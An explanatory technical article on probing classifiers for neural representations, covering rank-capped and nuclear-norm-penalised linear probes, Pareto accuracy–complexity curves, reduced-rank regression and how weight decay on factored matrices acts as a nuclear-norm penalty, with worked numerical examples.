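# Rank and nuclear-norm constrained probes and their accuracy–complexity curves

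## Why probes are compared along a range of complexities

A probe is a small supervised model that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to test whether they carry some property of the input. The network has usually learned a different task, such as predicting missing words. To probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs annotated sentences through the network, records the vector it computes for each word, and trains a classifier to predict the annotation (say, NOUN or VERB) from the vector alone. If the classifier does well on words outside its training set, researchers usually conclude that the vectors hold information about parts of speech. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method in language processing to 2015 work on word vectors.

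A probe with enough capacity can learn to tag words by itself, so its score partly reflects its own ability to learn the task. Nobody has a principled rule for how small a probe must be to prevent this, so some researchers train probes across a range of complexities and examine the whole accuracy–complexity curve.

### The linear probe and its rank

The vector a network assigns to a word at a given layer is that word's representation, $h$, a list of $d$ numbers. The representation is frozen: training changes the probe and leaves the network alone. The simplest common probe is linear:

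$$p(t \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per tag and one column per coordinate of $h$, so $Wh$ is a list of scores, one for each tag. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores, which turns the scores into probabilities.

Take the sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love", which Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use as examples. The word "blind" is an adjective in one and a verb in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its representation has only two coordinates, (1, 1) in the first sentence and (0.2, 2) in the second, and that the probe chooses between ADJECTIVE and VERB with

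$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first sentence, ADJECTIVE scores 3 and VERB scores 1, so the probe gives ADJECTIVE a probability of 0.88. In the second, the scores are 0.6 and 2, so it gives VERB a probability of 0.80.

Now apply $W$ to every vector of length one. Those vectors form a circle, and $W$ stretches the circle into an ellipse whose half-axes have lengths 3 and 1. These lengths are the singular values of $W$. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero, here two. Compare

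$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which squashes the circle flat onto a line. Its singular values are about 3.16 and 0, so its rank is one. Yet $W'$ gives exactly the same probabilities as $W$ for every possible word, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, and that difference is $3h_1 - h_2$ in both cases. The probe only ever needed one direction. With hundreds of coordinates and a dozen or more tags the same idea becomes useful: a probe of rank $r$ reads $r$ independent directions of the representation and is blind to the rest.

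### What the probes predict, and from what

Three tasks recur in this literature. In part-of-speech labelling, the probe predicts a word's tag from that word's vector alone. Dependency arc labelling uses a dependency tree, which links each word to its head, the word it depends on. The probe receives the vectors of two linked words and predicts their grammatical relation. For example, "love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the direct object in "greed can blind love".

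Dependency parsing is harder, since the probe has to find the links. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) simplified an existing parser for this task. They removed its recurrent layer, so information about context can enter only through the representations. Two small networks transform each word's vector, one for its role as a possible head and one for its role as a dependent. A matrix then scores every pairing, and a softmax over the candidates gives each word's most probable head.

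The representations differ mainly in how much of that context they hold. A one-hot representation marks only which word type (which entry in the vocabulary) is present. A random representation gives each word type an arbitrary fixed vector. fastText also gives each word type one vector, but learns it from large amounts of text. ELMo, a recurrent network, computes a new vector for every occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. BERT does the same with a transformer. So "blind" has the same vector in both example sentences under one-hot, random and fastText, but different vectors under ELMo and BERT.

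### If only accuracy counts

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. The accompanying blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares probing to training a neural network to label the photographs a camera takes. Nobody concludes from this that the camera has learned to classify images.

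Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues rejected the question as a false dichotomy. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the tag $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. No one can compute the second term directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy loss is at least as large in expectation. Subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Under this definition, one should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

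The same paper then shows that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, as long as no two different sentences produce the same vectors. This is a mild assumption when the vectors are real-valued. BERT computes the vectors from the sentence by a fixed procedure, so they cannot add information about the tags, and under this assumption the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, so no information is lost. A perfect probe on BERT would therefore measure how far English sentences determine their tags, which is a fact about English. The same proof applies to an untrained network with random weights, provided it keeps sentences distinct.

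Real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best, yet their estimates left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about Basque tags given BERT's vector and only 0.29 given fastText's. In theory, BERT's vector can't leave more uncertainty than fastText's, because it determines the word type and hence the fastText vector. They attribute the discrepancy to how hard the relevant functions are to learn from finite data, and they call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but don't attempt one. That call seems right, because probing scores in practice largely measure ease, which can't be defined without some limit on effort.

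### If only simplicity counts

The opposite policy is to prefer the representation that works best with the simplest probe. In the extreme case, $W$ is all zeros and the probe gives every tag the same probability, so all representations perform equally well.

For easy tasks, a word's identity is usually enough to predict its label. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues tested a dictionary that gives each known word its most common tag in the training data and each unknown word the most common tag overall. It gets 86% of English tags right, and between 72% and 87% across five languages. A one-hot representation gives the probe the word's identity directly. BERT's vector also contains that identity, but mixed with other information, and a tightly restricted probe may lack the capacity to separate it out. The researchers found that one-hot vectors outperformed BERT under tight limits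 on the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. If simplicity were the only criterion, one-hot vectors would therefore count as the best representation of syntax, even though they encode only which word is present.

### Should the limit be linearity?

One common solution is to fix the complexity by allowing only linear probes. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, argued for this approach in image classifiers, comparing the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Information can only be lost from one layer to the next, yet later layers are more useful. Similarly, the raw bytes of a lion photograph contain more information than the picture, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the picture. A classifier's last layer is linear, so training pushes the features it receives to become linearly separable,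 and a linear probe measures how close each earlier layer's features are to being separable in this way. In ResNet-50, the linear probes' error fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block measured. Training a linear probe is also a convex problem, so a bad score cannot be blamed on a poor local minimum. Probe scores need a baseline, though, because layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% in a small digit classifier.

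Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, object that most intermediate layers face no such pressure. A layer has to be usable by the layer after it, which may be nothing like a linear classifier. If a probe can extract tags from a recurrent language model's first recurrent layer but not from its input embeddings, this need not mean that tags depend heavily on context. The recurrent layer processes each embedding together with a context vector that the probe does not receive, so the embedding may encode the tag in a form the probe cannot use. They argue that a simple probe's failure to extract a property does not prove the property is absent. They also object to complex probes, because the scores depend on the probe's architecture. Their own method compares the language model's vectors with those of a separately trained tagger to find directions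 in which the two correlate. When they ran an ordinary one-hidden-layer probe over the course of training, its results stayed fairly flat while the language model's representations changed substantially.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes for the reasons Alain and Bengio gave, and reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy without changing any conclusion. Belinkov calls similar earlier reports somewhat anecdotal and points out that the ranking of two representations can flip under a different measure. However, Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested probes that multiply two linear readings of the vector. On a task about agreement between tokens, these beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive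 example above a random negative one. The product of two readings is positive exactly when they have the same sign, which no weighted sum can detect.

Lee and Kondor also prove that if a family of single-score probes has finitely many degrees of freedom, does not depend on the coordinate system in which the network stores its vectors, and is closed under addition and scaling, then it must consist of the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case, which makes them a reasonable starting point, but the result does not determine how high the degree should go.

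### From a score to a curve

Alain and Bengio seem right that probes should measure ease of extraction, and Saphra and Lopez seem right that extraction by a linear map is only one definition of easy. Neither argument determines how complex a probe should be. In *Pareto Probing*, Saphra and Pimentel later treated accuracy and complexity as two objectives and reported the trade-off between them. They accept that probing was "nonsensical" under the earlier, purely information-theoretic definition.

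Suppose a rank-2 probe reaches 80% accuracy on representation A and 70% on B, while a rank-10 probe reaches 90% on A and 95% on B. A is better at rank 2 but B is better at rank 10, so if a paper reported only one rank, its choice of rank would determine which representation looked better. Plotting accuracy against rank shows that a low-rank probe can extract more from A, while a higher-rank probe can extract more from B.

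To compare probes across complexities, a researcher limits the probe, for example by capping its rank, penalizing its nuclear norm or narrowing the hidden layer of a nonlinear probe, and then varies that limit. In their linear experiments, Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 probes for each combination of language, representation and task, 50 with a rank cap and 50 under the nuclear-norm objective. Many of these are redundant because another probe is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and strictly better on one of the two. Discarding them leaves the Pareto frontier. The area under the frontier, up to a chosen maximum complexity, is called the Pareto hypervolume and summarizes the frontier in one number. Pimentel and colleagues advise publishing it only alongside the curve, because a single number on its own would bring back the problem they set out to avoid.

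## Limiting the rank of a linear probe

To hold a linear probe to rank $r$, researchers replace its weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones:

$$W = LR$$

For $k$ tags and representations of length $d$, $L$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns, while $R$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. The probe first computes $Rh$, a list of only $r$ numbers, and $L$ then turns those numbers into $k$ tag scores. The rank-one matrix from the "blind" example splits like this:

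$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The product $W$ has rank at most $r$, because each of its columns is a linear combination of the $r$ columns of $L$. Every matrix of rank $r$ or less has a factorisation of this shape, so the constraint excludes only matrices of rank above $r$.

Gradient descent adjusts $L$ and $R$ together to reduce the probe's cross-entropy loss. The researcher must fix $r$ before training, so plotting an accuracy–complexity curve requires a separate training run for each rank. Hewitt and Liang trained tagging probes at ranks 2, 4, 10 and 45, alongside a default of 1,000. Pimentel and colleagues used the same factorisation and describe it as a limit on capacity, because a rank-5 probe cannot represent a function that depends on six directions, whatever the training data.

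### Why not minimise the rank itself?

It would be more direct to add the rank to the training loss and let the optimiser find the balance. Gradient descent can't do this. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \varepsilon \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank two when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and rank one when $\varepsilon$ is 0. Almost everywhere, a small change to the weights leaves the rank the same, so the gradient of the rank is zero. Where the rank jumps, the gradient is undefined.

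Rank isn't convex either. A convex function's value at the midpoint of two inputs never exceeds the average of its values at those inputs. A matrix with a single 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere has rank one, as does a matrix with its single 1 in the bottom right corner, but their average has rank two. *Approximation Theory of Matrix Rank Minimization and Its Application to Quadratic Equations* (2010) notes that minimising rank is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

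Measuring the rank of a probe after training doesn't help much, because ordinary training almost never makes a singular value exactly zero. An unrestricted probe therefore usually has the highest rank its shape allows, even if most of its singular values are tiny.

Factorising $W$ gives the loss a gradient everywhere, but the problem still isn't convex. Negating both $L$ and $R$ in a trained probe leaves their product unchanged. Halfway between the original and negated versions, both matrices are zero and every tag gets the same probability. If the loss were convex, that useless probe would be at least as good as the trained one. Alain and Bengio liked linear probes partly because a poor local minimum could never explain a bad score, but a rank cap removes that guarantee.

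Training loss provides a partial check on the optimiser. Every rank-5 probe also satisfies a rank limit of 6, so the lowest achievable training loss cannot rise as the limit $r$ increases. If the measured training loss rises, the optimiser has failed and the researcher should restart it. Accuracy on new words could also fall because of overfitting, although Pimentel and colleagues expected little of it in their experiments, which had few features and large training sets. Researchers who want a convex problem usually replace the rank with the nuclear norm, as *Lecture notes on non-convex algorithms for low-rank matrix recovery* (2021) explains.

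### Reduced-rank regression

Statisticians have studied linear maps of limited rank since the 1950s. Anderson (1951), in *Estimating Linear Restrictions on Regression Coefficients for Multivariate Normal Distributions*, derived maximum-likelihood estimates for regressions that predict several numerical outcomes from several variables, when the coefficient matrix has a known, reduced rank. He also derived a test of whether the rank equals a given number. Bunea, She and Wegkamp (2010), in *Adaptive Rank Penalized Estimators in Multivariate Regression*, trace the method to Anderson and its name, reduced-rank regression, to a 1975 paper by Izenman. They note that ordinary least squares fits a separate regression for each outcome, even when the outcomes are correlated. Capping the rank at $r$ makes all the outcomes share the same $r$ linear combinations of the predictors.

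With squared error, the problem has an exact solution even though it isn't convex. *Asymptotic theory for maximum likelihood estimates in reduced-rank multivariate generalized linear models* (Bura, Duarte and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula. One fits the unrestricted regression, then projects the fit onto the $r$ directions in outcome space that account for the largest share of the total squared size of its predictions on the training data. In this special case, one can also minimise a loss that includes the rank itself. Bunea and colleagues add a penalty $\mu$ for each unit of rank, and the best rank is then the number of singular values of the prediction matrix that are at least $\sqrt{\mu}$.

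Tags are categories, so a tagging probe is trained with cross-entropy, which has no closed-form solution. According to Bura and colleagues, Yee and Hastie were the first to extend reduced-rank regression to a class of models that covers categorical outcomes. Their algorithm alternates between the two factors, fitting one while holding the other fixed, and each half-step is a convex problem. In one application, they related the marital status of 4,105 men in a New Zealand workforce study to lifestyle and psychological variables. A rank-limited tagging probe is the same kind of model, with tags in place of marital status and word vectors in place of the lifestyle and psychological variables.

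### Truncating a probe after training

Another way to get a low-rank probe, which takes less compute, is to train a single full probe, compute its singular value decomposition, and set all but the $r$ largest singular values to zero. One training run then gives a probe of every rank, and each rank-$r$ probe is the rank-$r$ matrix with the smallest sum of squared differences from the original's entries.

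The trouble is that a matrix close to $W$ need not make similar predictions. Suppose a regression has the weights

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the first coordinate of the representation is typically about 0.1 in size, while the second is about 10. The first coordinate contributes about 0.3 to the predictions and the second about 10. Truncation to rank one keeps the direction with singular value 3 and so discards nearly everything the regression predicts. Reduced-rank regression ranks directions by the size of the predictions and keeps the other one.

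In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) compared training at low rank with truncating after training on GPT-2 Small. They trained lenses, which are linear maps that turn a language model's intermediate vector into an estimate of its final next-token distribution. The comparison carries over to probes, although a lens doesn't classify a labelled property and the rank limit applied to the lens's difference from the identity matrix, not to the whole map. They scored each lens at the final layer by the KL divergence between its distribution and the model's, where lower is better. A lens trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the full-rank lens. Truncating the full-rank lens to rank 64 increased the divergence by 54%, and projecting it onto 64 random dimensions increased it more than tenfold.

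Training the lens at full rank did not produce a low-rank solution. The best rank-64 approximation of that lens's difference from the identity matrix kept only 59% of the sum of the difference's squared entries. The lens trained at rank 64 was therefore a different solution that predicted nearly as well. Pettyjohn and colleagues explain that, to make similar predictions, two maps need to agree only on vectors the model actually produces, and even there they can differ in ways that don't affect the output distribution.

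*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that a linear probe reached 85% accuracy after truncation to rank 80 and 99% after truncation to rank 120. The paper compares the truncated probes with a more structured probe that has as many parameters as the rank-80 version, and infers that the structured probe has found more than a low-rank decomposition. That may well be right, but a probe trained at rank 80 might have done much better than 85%, so truncation alone can't establish how many directions the task needs.

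### Counting the weights

A linear probe that predicts 17 part-of-speech tags from vectors of length 768, the width of BERT's base version, has $17 \times 768 = 13{,}056$ weights in the full matrix $W$. At rank 5, $L$ has $17 \times 5$ weights and $R$ has $5 \times 768$, for a total of $5 \times (17 + 768) = 3{,}925$.

Some of those are redundant. For any invertible $5 \times 5$ matrix $M$,

$$(LM^{-1})(MR) = LR$$

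so one can alter the two factors in 25 independent ways without changing the probe. That leaves 3,900 free parameters. The general count is $r(k + d - r)$, which agrees with the formula Bunea and colleagues give, provided the training vectors span all $d$ dimensions.

| Rank | Weights, d = 768 | Free parameters, d = 768 | Weights, d = 300 | Free parameters, d = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 784 | 317 | 316 |
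| 2 | 1,570 | 1,566 | 634 | 630 |
| 5 | 3,925 | 3,900 | 1,585 | 1,560 |
| 10 | 7,850 | 7,750 | 3,170 | 3,070 |
| 16 | 12,560 | 12,304 | 5,072 | 4,816 |
| 17 | 13,345 | 13,056 | 5,389 | 5,100 |

At rank 17, the two factors have more weights than the matrix they replace, but the same number of free parameters.

The columns for $d = 300$, a common length for fastText vectors, show that probes of equal rank can differ in size. A rank-5 probe on 768-dimensional vectors has about two and a half times as many weights as a rank-5 probe on 300-dimensional ones. A probe on the shorter vectors would need a rank of about 12 to have as many weights. When BERT and fastText are compared at equal rank, BERT's probe has more weights to fit, and when they are compared at equal weight count, fastText's probe can use more directions.

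One-hot vectors are a more extreme case. Their length is the size of the vocabulary, so with 10,000 word types a rank-5 probe has $5 \times (17 + 10{,}000) = 50{,}085$ weights. Pimentel and colleagues implemented one-hot representations as word vectors learned together with the probe, which has much the same effect because each word type in the training data gets its own $r$ adjustable numbers. A rank-5 probe on one-hot vectors can store a good deal about individual words, and it would not look simple if one counted weights instead of rank.

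### The ceiling set by the number of tags

A matrix with $k$ rows has rank at most $k$, so a linear probe for 17 tags has rank at most 17, but rank 16 is always enough. Subtracting the last row of $W$ from every row changes all of a given word's tag scores by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. The last row becomes zero, so the new matrix has rank at most 16.

A rank sweep for tagging therefore has only 16 useful settings, however long the vectors are. Hewitt and Liang used a tagset of 45, so their linear probes at "rank 45" and "rank 1,000" were both effectively unrestricted, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Only ranks 2, 4 and 10 constrained the probe, and they favoured 10. The ceiling can also differ between languages in the same study. Pimentel and colleagues used the set of tags found in each language, so a treebank with 15 tags has a ceiling of 14.

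A probe with two classes needs only a single direction, so its rank never has to exceed one. This applies to the ADJECTIVE–VERB probe for "blind" and to a probe for any yes/no property, such as whether a noun is plural. Every rank limit from one upwards allows the same predictions, so a rank sweep is uninformative. The direction may depend on one coordinate or on a fine balance of hundreds, but the rank is one in both cases, so yes/no properties need some other measure of complexity.

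Two directions can be enough to tell 17 tags apart, so the ceiling doesn't imply that a probe needs 16. Suppose $R$ maps each word to a point in the plane, and the words of each tag cluster at their own angle around the origin. If the rows of $L$ have equal length and each points toward a different cluster, the tag whose cluster is closest in angle to a word gets the highest score, and the probe can separate all 17 tags. The accuracy of a low-rank probe therefore depends on how the representation arranges the tags.

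At rank one, the way a probe includes its bias affects how many tags it can predict. Hewitt and Liang add a bias $b$ outside the factorised matrix, so each tag's score is a linear function of the single number $Rh$, with its own slope and intercept. Any number of tags can therefore have the highest score for some value of $Rh$. Pimentel and colleagues mention another option, which is to append a constant 1 to every representation. The rank cap then applies to the bias too, and each score is the tag's weight times one shared number. The probe chooses the tag with the largest weight when that number is positive and the tag with the smallest weight when it is negative, so it can never choose more than two of the 17 tags. Two papers could report quite different accuracies at rank one for this reason alone.

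The class ceiling applies only when $L$ produces one score per class directly from $Rh$. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe for dependency edges scores pairs of words with a $d \times d$ matrix, so its rank can be as high as $d$. The four caps they tried (5, 10, 50 and 100) all restricted it. Probes that predict distances between words can also have rank up to $d$. Replacing $L$ with a small nonlinear network would remove the class ceiling too.

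### Changing the coordinates

Applying an invertible matrix $M$ to every representation does not change the best accuracy a linear probe can achieve at each rank. Such a matrix might multiply every representation by 10, stretch one coordinate a hundredfold, or mix all the coordinates. Each word's vector $h$ becomes $Mh$, and a probe with weights $WM^{-1}$ makes the same predictions from the new vectors as $W$ made from the old ones. The two probes have the same rank because multiplying by an invertible matrix does not change the number of independent directions.

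This is an advantage when comparing networks, because the scale and coordinate system of a network's vectors are largely accidental. This property holds for the best probe of each rank, but trained probes can depart from it. For example, weight decay penalises large weights and so favours directions in which the representation is large. Truncation lacks the property because multiplying by $M^{-1}$ changes the singular values and can change which are largest.

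The drawback is that rank doesn't reflect how strongly the network encodes something. A direction that carries a millionth of the vectors' variance adds one to the probe's rank, just as the direction with the most variance does. Bunea and colleagues address a related problem in regression. They give the example of a coefficient matrix of rank 100 in which 97 singular values are nearly zero, and propose counting only the singular values of the noise-free predictions that exceed a noise level. This "effective rank" is the number of directions one could hope to recover from the data.

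### How a 2026 study chose its rank

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used a low-rank probe to look for plans that a language model had not followed. The model, Gemma-4-31B-it, chose between two routes through a small graph described in text. Given the model's internal vector just before the answer, the probe had to identify which of six candidates was the second state along the route the model did not take. It scored each candidate with a bilinear form, $z^\top U V^\top e$, where $z$ is the internal vector and $e$ is the candidate's embedding. The number of columns in $U$ and $V$ caps the probe's rank.

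Sion tried ranks 8 and 32 at 17 positions in the network, with four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds, for a total of 408 probes. It selected by accuracy on 77 validation pairs, counting a pair as correct only if the probe was right about both graphs, and broke ties in favor of the lower rank. This selected rank 8, but no configuration scored above 0.030 (roughly two of the 77 pairs), and random guessing would score about 0.028. On the sealed test set, the chosen probe scored 0.020, compared with 0.195 for a baseline that used only features of the text and the model's choice.

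The preference for rank 8 is not evidence of how many directions the model uses for this purpose, since the probe detected no signal at either rank. The probe was also large, even at rank 8. The internal vectors have 5,376 coordinates, so the matrix $U$ alone has 43,008 weights, and Sion had 2,625 training examples for this selection stage. Pettyjohn and colleagues had better evidence for choosing rank 64. They tried nine ranks from 1 to 384, and the mean divergence fell from 0.799 at rank 8 to 0.600 at rank 64, but only to 0.574 at rank 128.

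## Penalising the nuclear norm

A rank cap forces the researcher to choose a whole number before training, and it makes the optimisation non-convex. Penalising the nuclear norm replaces the whole number with a continuous setting and keeps the problem convex. The nuclear norm of a weight matrix $W$ is the sum of its singular values:

$$\|W\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(W)$$

Write diag(3, 1) for the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which is the ADJECTIVE–VERB probe for "blind". Its nuclear norm is 3 + 1 = 4. Pimentel and colleagues trained their norm-penalised probes to minimise

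$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t^{(i)} \mid h^{(i)}) + \lambda \|W\|_*$$

The first term is the cross-entropy summed over the $n$ training examples, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the nuclear norm. At $\lambda = 0$ the probe is unrestricted, and when $\lambda$ is large enough the best matrix is all zeros. Because the first term is a sum rather than an average, the same $\lambda$ constrains the probe less on a larger treebank. For example, duplicating every training example has the same effect as halving $\lambda$.

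Both terms are convex in $W$, so every local minimum is a global one. This restores the guarantee that Alain and Bengio valued in linear probes. Statisticians also fit this kind of model. *Nuclear penalized multinomial regression* (2017) used it to predict the outcomes of at-bats in baseball.

### In what sense does the norm approximate rank?

A probe with a single weight $w$ has rank 0 if $w$ is zero and rank 1 otherwise, and its nuclear norm is $|w|$. Between −1 and 1, $|w|$ is the convex envelope of the rank, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank on that interval.

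The nuclear norm is likewise the convex envelope of rank on the set of matrices whose largest singular value is at most one. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo explain this theorem in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2007) and credit it to earlier work by Fazel. If the largest singular value can be as high as $M$, the envelope is $\|W\|_*/M$.

Without the bound on the largest singular value, the envelope is zero everywhere, because rank never exceeds the smaller dimension of the matrix and a convex function bounded above on the whole space must be constant. Pimentel and colleagues call the nuclear norm the tightest convex relaxation of rank and omit the bound, yet their probes can lie far outside the unit ball. Their tagging plots extend to nuclear norms of 400. A matrix of rank 17 with that norm has a largest singular value of at least 23.5,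 and its nuclear norm is not a lower bound on its rank.

Minimising the nuclear norm often finds a low-rank matrix. Recht and colleagues took an image of the MIT logo, a 46-by-81 matrix of rank 5, and tried to reconstruct it from random weighted sums of its 3,726 pixels. With about 1,200 sums, they recovered the image almost perfectly by choosing the matrix of smallest nuclear norm that matched the sums. They also proved that this method finds the lowest-rank solution when the measurements nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix.

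A probe's training data come with no such guarantee, and it is easy to build a case in which the lowest norm and the lowest rank disagree. Suppose that three of four weights are already settled and the fourth, $x$, is free:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

Setting $x = 10$ gives rank one and a nuclear norm of 10.1. The smallest possible norm is 2, at $x = 0.1$, where the matrix has rank two.

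### One optimisation step

The nuclear norm has no gradient at matrices where a singular value is zero, so the standard method splits each update into two steps. The optimiser first takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy alone. It then subtracts a threshold $\tau$, equal to the step size times $\lambda$, from every singular value and replaces any negative results with zero, leaving the singular vectors unchanged.

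Suppose the current weights are diag(3.1, 0.9, 0.3), the gradient of the cross-entropy is diag(1, −1, 1), the step size is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 4. The gradient step gives

$$Y = \mathrm{diag}(3.0,\ 1.0,\ 0.2)$$

The threshold is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the second part of the update gives

$$\mathrm{diag}(2.6,\ 0.6,\ 0)$$

The rank has dropped from three to two, and the third direction has gone completely. Cai, Candès and Shen (2008), in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion*, proved that this operation, called singular-value soft-thresholding, gives the unique matrix $X$ that minimises

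$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|X - Y\|_F^2 + \tau\|X\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared entries. The new matrix thus strikes the best balance between staying close to $Y$ and having a small norm. In the example one can check each singular value separately. For the third, the optimiser minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(x - 0.2)^2 + 0.4x$ over $x \geq 0$. The slope at zero is +0.2 and increases from there, so the minimum is exactly at zero.

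Plain gradient descent on the whole objective also subtracts 0.4 from each singular value, because the norm's slope is 1 with respect to every positive singular value, however small. But it does not stop at zero, so the result is diag(2.6, 0.6, −0.2). Singular values are never negative, so the third is 0.2, with its direction reversed, and the rank is still three. If the cross-entropy has no further effect on that entry, the next step adds 0.4 and returns it to 0.2, and later steps keep moving it between −0.2 and 0.2. A smaller step size makes these jumps smaller, but Recht and colleagues note that methods of this kind usually need step sizes that shrink towards zero to converge.

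A researcher who trains with an ordinary optimiser should therefore report the norm, or count only singular values above a stated cutoff. Soft-thresholding avoids the problem but requires a singular value decomposition at every step. *Comments on Efficient Singular Value Thresholding Computation* (Zhou, 2020) identifies this decomposition as part of the main computational burden in several such algorithms. The extra computation hardly matters for a 17-by-768 probe, since Cai and colleagues solved some 30,000-by-30,000 problems in 17 minutes on a 2008 desktop computer.

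### Weight decay on two factors

Many researchers apply a nuclear-norm penalty without intending to. Weight decay penalises the squared entries of the weights, and if a probe is stored as a product $W = LR$, as in a rank-capped probe, decay on the two factors acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product:

$$\|W\|_* = \min_{LR = W} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|L\|_F^2 + \|R\|_F^2\right)$$

To see why, consider one direction with singular value $\sigma$. The two factors scale it by numbers $a$ and $b$ with $ab = \sigma$. The penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$ is at least $ab$, with equality only when $a = b = \sqrt{\sigma}$. The smallest possible penalty for the direction is therefore $\sigma$, and summing over directions gives the nuclear norm. For diag(3, 1), setting both factors to diag($\sqrt{3}$, 1) gives the minimum penalty of ½(4 + 4) = 4. Setting $L$ to the whole matrix and $R$ to the identity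 gives a penalty of ½(10 + 2) = 6.

*Exploring Low Rank Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) credits the result to Srebro and Shraibman (2005), and *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) gives a short proof. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) points out that the result also applies to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a product of two thin matrices to a network's weights.

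The identity describes the factors with the smallest decay penalty for a given product. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that, for any differentiable loss, every local minimum of the loss with decay on the factors has balanced factors, which attain this smallest penalty. Their product is a local minimum of the loss with the nuclear-norm penalty, among matrices that respect the rank cap. The paper also shows that, in the limit of very small gradient steps and with bounded weights, the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially during training.

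If $r$ is 17 and there are 17 tags, the factorisation excludes no matrix, and the norm-penalised problem is convex. Any local minimum that gradient descent finds in $L$ and $R$ is therefore a global minimum, even though the loss isn't convex in the factors. Unwanted singular values then decay exponentially towards zero but don't reach it, so counting the rank still requires a cutoff.

Decay on a single undivided matrix has no such effect on rank. Kobayashi and colleagues analysed squared error with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. In this case, decay on one matrix divides every singular value of the unpenalised solution by $1 + \lambda$, so none disappears. Decay on two factors subtracts $\lambda$ from each singular value and removes those at or below $\lambda$. For unpenalised values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and $\lambda = 0.4$, a single matrix keeps all five, while the factored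 version keeps three, which shrink to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. When they trained a pair of 5-by-5 matrices towards a target with these five values, the singular values fell linearly to zero as the penalty rose, as predicted.

A rank-5 probe trained with weight decay on its factors is therefore limited in both rank and nuclear norm, so two papers that both report "rank 5" may have restricted their probes differently. To avoid the nuclear-norm penalty, a researcher can instead penalise the squared Frobenius norm of the product $LR$, which *Exploring Low Rank Training* calls Frobenius decay. Splitting $W$ into more factors strengthens the preference for low rank. According to *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025), decay on $m$ factors penalises the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power $2/m$. With three factors the power is two-thirds, and as it falls towards zero the sum approaches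 the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank. However, any power below one makes the penalty non-convex.

### Equal norms, different probes

Rank counts directions and the nuclear norm adds up their strengths, so the two measures can order the same probes differently.

| Matrix | Rank | Nuclear norm | Nuclear norm squared | Squared Frobenius norm | Norm ÷ largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
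| diag(3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 10 | 1.33 |
| diag(2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| diag(4, 0) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

All three matrices have the same nuclear norm, but diag(4, 0) maps the second coordinate to zero. The last column is a compromise that *Exploring Low Rank Training* uses to measure effective rank. It never exceeds the rank, and multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change it.

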